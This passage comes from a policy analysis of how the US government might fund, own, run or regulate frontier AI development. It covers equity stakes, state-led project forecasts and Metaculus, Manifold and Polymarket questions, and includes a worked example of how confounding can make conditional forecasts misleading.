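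Seven years later, most of this looks right. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, academics make up a smaller share of the witnesses on AI in Congress, and the Defense Department has pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military uses. Leung gave no dates or probabilities in her summary of these predictions, so they would have been hard to refute. They still suggest that a dominant government customer would want access, secrecy and an advantage over rivals. It might also set safety conditions, but the department that needed the product would be checking its own supplier, and outsiders would see little of the result.

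### Shares for the state

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes in companies overlook their civic benefits. The argument is persuasive for AI because government stakes would return some income to citizens if the technology moves it from workers to shareholders, and a government with voting shares could press companies for safety.

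In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer writes that each revolution in information technology eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth. He is right that the calls recur, and the American internet grew very quickly after the government gave up control of it. But that is an argument about growth, and his opponents mostly worry about who receives the gains and who controls the risks.

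*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the concern that the stake could also give the government a conflict of interest as a regulator. A rule that cut a company's market value by $100 billion would cost a 5 percent shareholder $5 billion. But the federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so it has long had a larger financial interest in these companies than the new shares would add. The shares would change the politics more than the government's financial interest, particularly if voters received the dividends directly.

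Who holds the shares and whether they carry votes matter more than the size of the deal. Non-voting shares held by a separate fund would probably neither strengthen nor weaken regulation much. The Commerce Department already holds the government's shares in Intel, and all three of the December bills would place the new AI regulator in the same department. If the department also held voting shares in the laboratories, it would have the two duties the Atomic Energy Commission had, promoting an industry and regulating it.

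### A project that the state runs

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated how likely a government-led project is to build the first AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold. They assumed that an American developer would build such a system by the end of 2035. The paper counts a project as government-led if the government decides when to start and stop training the model and acquires the finished model, so strict regulation of a private laboratory would not count.

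On average, respondents gave a 34 percent chance of a government-led project, with an average 90 percent range of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts said 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. The most likely form was a consortium of laboratories, at 14 percent, followed by a single private contractor, at 9 percent. Respondents gave 4 percent each to nationalising a company midway and to building the system in a government laboratory, and 3 percent to legally compelling a company.

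The organisers also showed the participants data on 35 American innovations. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects, 57 percent of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 23 percent of past AI developments. Weighting five such groups equally gave a 59 percent chance of a government-led project. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, though the workshop changed their minds very little overall. Their reasons for staying below 59 percent included the beliefs that the government would prefer to support private companies (four participants) and that the system might arrive before officials could organise a project (also four).

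The participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would run the project if it happened. Officials could order such a project to stop a training run, a power that no private laboratory's regulator can yet count on. But the project would probably not need outside permission. American weapons plants had no outside licensing authority even when private contractors ran them, and a consortium or a single contractor, the two most likely forms for the project, would work similarly.

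A state AI project could bring early and strict rules for everyone else. In 1946 Congress barred private companies from owning reactors, partly to keep secrets, and one workshop participant suggested that the government could ban the most advanced private AI research and hire the staff. Laboratories outside the project might then reach level 4 quickly. The claim that public money brings strong governance would then be correct, but the rules would mainly protect the project.

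### Who should build it?

*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) argues for publicly built AI, meaning models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. It argues that building a model gives officials practical experience they cannot get from regulating AI companies, even as strictly as electricity utilities. Researchers could study a public model's inner workings, which companies keep private. Citizens could influence the model through hearings or votes, whereas specialists usually draft industry rules.

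Vincent and colleagues concede that a public model must compete with private ones or risk irrelevance, though it could still train officials and serve science. They present it as both a complement and an alternative to regulation. A public model is a good answer to Kim's worry that a state loses its understanding of a technology it does not build. It would do less to help a government control AI, because a modest public model gives it no power over stronger private ones. Britain's nuclear history is also a warning, since ministers cited the public developer's expertise as a reason not to inspect it.

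Ball wants private bodies, authorised by the government, to oversee AI. He argues that nobody knows enough yet to write the right rules, that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several certifying bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. These bodies could also pass safety information between rival laboratories, which might break competition law if the laboratories shared it directly. The plan's great advantage is speed, because Congress would have to agree only on who may certify, not on every standard.

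Developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a reckless company could also decline to join. MONITOR and FRONTIER adopt part of the idea by relying on independent verification organisations, with a public regulator able to block a model. Ball's scheme would work for both private and listed companies but would do little for a state project, because it rewards joining with protection from lawsuits, and American law already shields the federal government from many of them.

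People also debate whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Supporters say a single project would end the race between Western companies, which tempts each to cut corners, and would have only one set of secrets to guard. Each extra project also adds another chance for someone to build a system that escapes control.

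*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines these claims and finds reasons for and against several of them. A single project would probably make it harder for China to steal a model, but China might try harder to steal one. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. According to the paper, a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

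Forethought thinks it is very unclear whether a single project would be better than several, and tentatively guesses that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the one ring* is a deliberately one-sided case against concentration, but it grants that having many competing projects may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Both sides would concede something if an outside body could stop a single project. A court, a separate regulator or a congressional committee with full access might be able to fill that role. One proposed compromise would limit a closely monitored central project to the most expensive stage of training and let private companies compete over everything built on its models.

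### A gap in a forecast can appear without any effect

Forecasters might think a binding testing law is much more likely if the government runs an AI project, even if the project would not help bring about the law. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

A serious AI crisis has a 20 percent chance of happening. A state project follows with 50 percent probability after a crisis and 5 percent otherwise. A testing law follows with 60 percent probability after a crisis and 15 percent otherwise, whoever funds AI. The probability of a state project is

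P(project) = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14

Of that 0.14, the crisis accounts for 0.10, so a forecaster who learns only that there is a state project should put the chance of a crisis at 0.10 / 0.14, or 71 percent. The chance of a law is then

P(law | project) = 0.714 × 0.60 + 0.286 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47

Without a project the chance of a crisis falls to 0.10 / 0.86, or about 12 percent, which gives

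P(law | no project) = 0.116 × 0.60 + 0.884 × 0.15 ≈ 0.20

The law is more than twice as likely with a state project (47 percent) as without one (20 percent), but the gap comes entirely from the crisis, since funding has no effect on the law. If a president started a project for reasons unrelated to any crisis, the chance of a law would remain 24 percent (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15).

Selection can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose that a state project makes legislators complacent and lowers the chance of a law by a third, to 40 percent after a crisis and 10 percent otherwise. Then

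P(law | project) = 0.714 × 0.40 + 0.286 × 0.10 ≈ 0.31

The forecast would still favour the project, at 31 percent against 20, while the project was making the law less likely.

### Existing forecasts and how they have fared

Estimates of the chance of a government takeover vary with the wording of the question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 82 users answering *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20 percent chance of control over any American AI company or project before 2029. On the same site, 69 users answering *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a 12 percent chance that the group would be part of a nationalised organisation. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* stood at 37 percent for a takeover before 2030.

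The Manifold figure is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent on Metaculus. Control of OpenAI would presumably count as control of an American AI company, so the narrower event has the higher probability, and its deadline is only one year later. The two sites drew on different people at different times, and news may explain part of the gap. The Manifold market rose by 15 points when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay predicting a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His deadline has not passed. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that by 2027 the government would control the leading developer's key decisions on training and release. The administration's informal say over releases is a step in that direction.

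Some forecasting questions about AI regulation have begun to resolve. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that a market on the betting site Polymarket resolved to No. Yet Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images faked with AI, in May 2025, so "AI safety bill" evidently meant something narrower than a law that binds AI companies.

Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* counts a ban on creating or releasing particular systems, or a limit on how companies train them. The price was 28 percent in the spring of 2026, after $98,173 of trading. By early June, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed 9 percent after about $99,000. The price fell 19 points while roughly a thousand dollars was traded, so neither price deserves much weight as a summary of informed opinion. With less than four weeks left and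 the main bills still unpassed, the market will very probably resolve to No. If it does, the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, would be 0.08 for the spring price and 0.01 for the June price. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25.

Conditional forecasts have a worse problem, because they can't be scored if the condition isn't met. Twelve Metaculus users estimated when AI would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted computing power before 2026. Their median date was July 2028 with a restriction and April 2027 without one, a delay of 15 months. No restriction came, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed one, and no one will learn whether the delay was realistic. If a state project had a 20 percent chance of happening, a forecast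 of what would follow it would have an 80 percent chance of going unscored.

### How to ask the question

One question in a 2026 contest from the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether the United States would enact "an AI safety federal statute or executive order". Forecasters would learn little about oversight from the answer, because a Yes could mean either a licensing law at level 4 or an order like that of 2 June, which required nothing of developers.

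A more useful question specifies the stage of funding, because a government that pays for training has different powers from one that buys AI services. It also specifies the country, the governance level, and the date the duty takes effect, which may be 18 months after signing. For example, a forecaster could ask, "If the federal government pays for more than half the cost of training a frontier model by the end of 2027, will a federal law in force on 31 December 2029 require every developer to get permission before releasing one?" The forecaster should then answer the same question without the funding condition.

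The forecaster should also say why the funding would change, to separate cause from selection. In the worked example, the answer is 60 percent after a crisis and 15 percent without one, with or without a project. Giving the estimates for the two cases separately shows that the project has no effect. Since most conditional questions will go unscored, short questions about events likely to happen either way, such as a committee vote or a contract, are a better test of whether the forecaster understands the politics.

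### Signs that should move an estimate

| Sign | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer hires an auditor by 31 December 2026, and the public learns what the auditors find | Raises the chance that informal federal oversight lasts, and that it is open |
| The new House votes on one of the three bills, or more Republicans support the SAFE AI Act | Raises the chance of a level 3 or 4 law |
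| A listed laboratory reports the federal government as a customer with 10 percent or more of its revenue | Makes contract conditions a more serious form of control |
| The Commerce Department receives voting shares in a laboratory it would regulate | Lowers the expected independence of the overseer |
| Congress sets aside tens of billions of dollars to train models, or officials gain the power to start and stop a training run | Raises the chance of a government-run project |
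| A bill exempts military or government-run systems from testing | Lowers expected outside scrutiny of such a project |

A serious accident or attack would raise the chances of both a law and a state project, so forecasters should raise both estimates right after such an event. If the government then announces a project, they should change their estimate for the law again only if they have reason to think the project itself would make the law more or less likely, such as an exemption in the bill.
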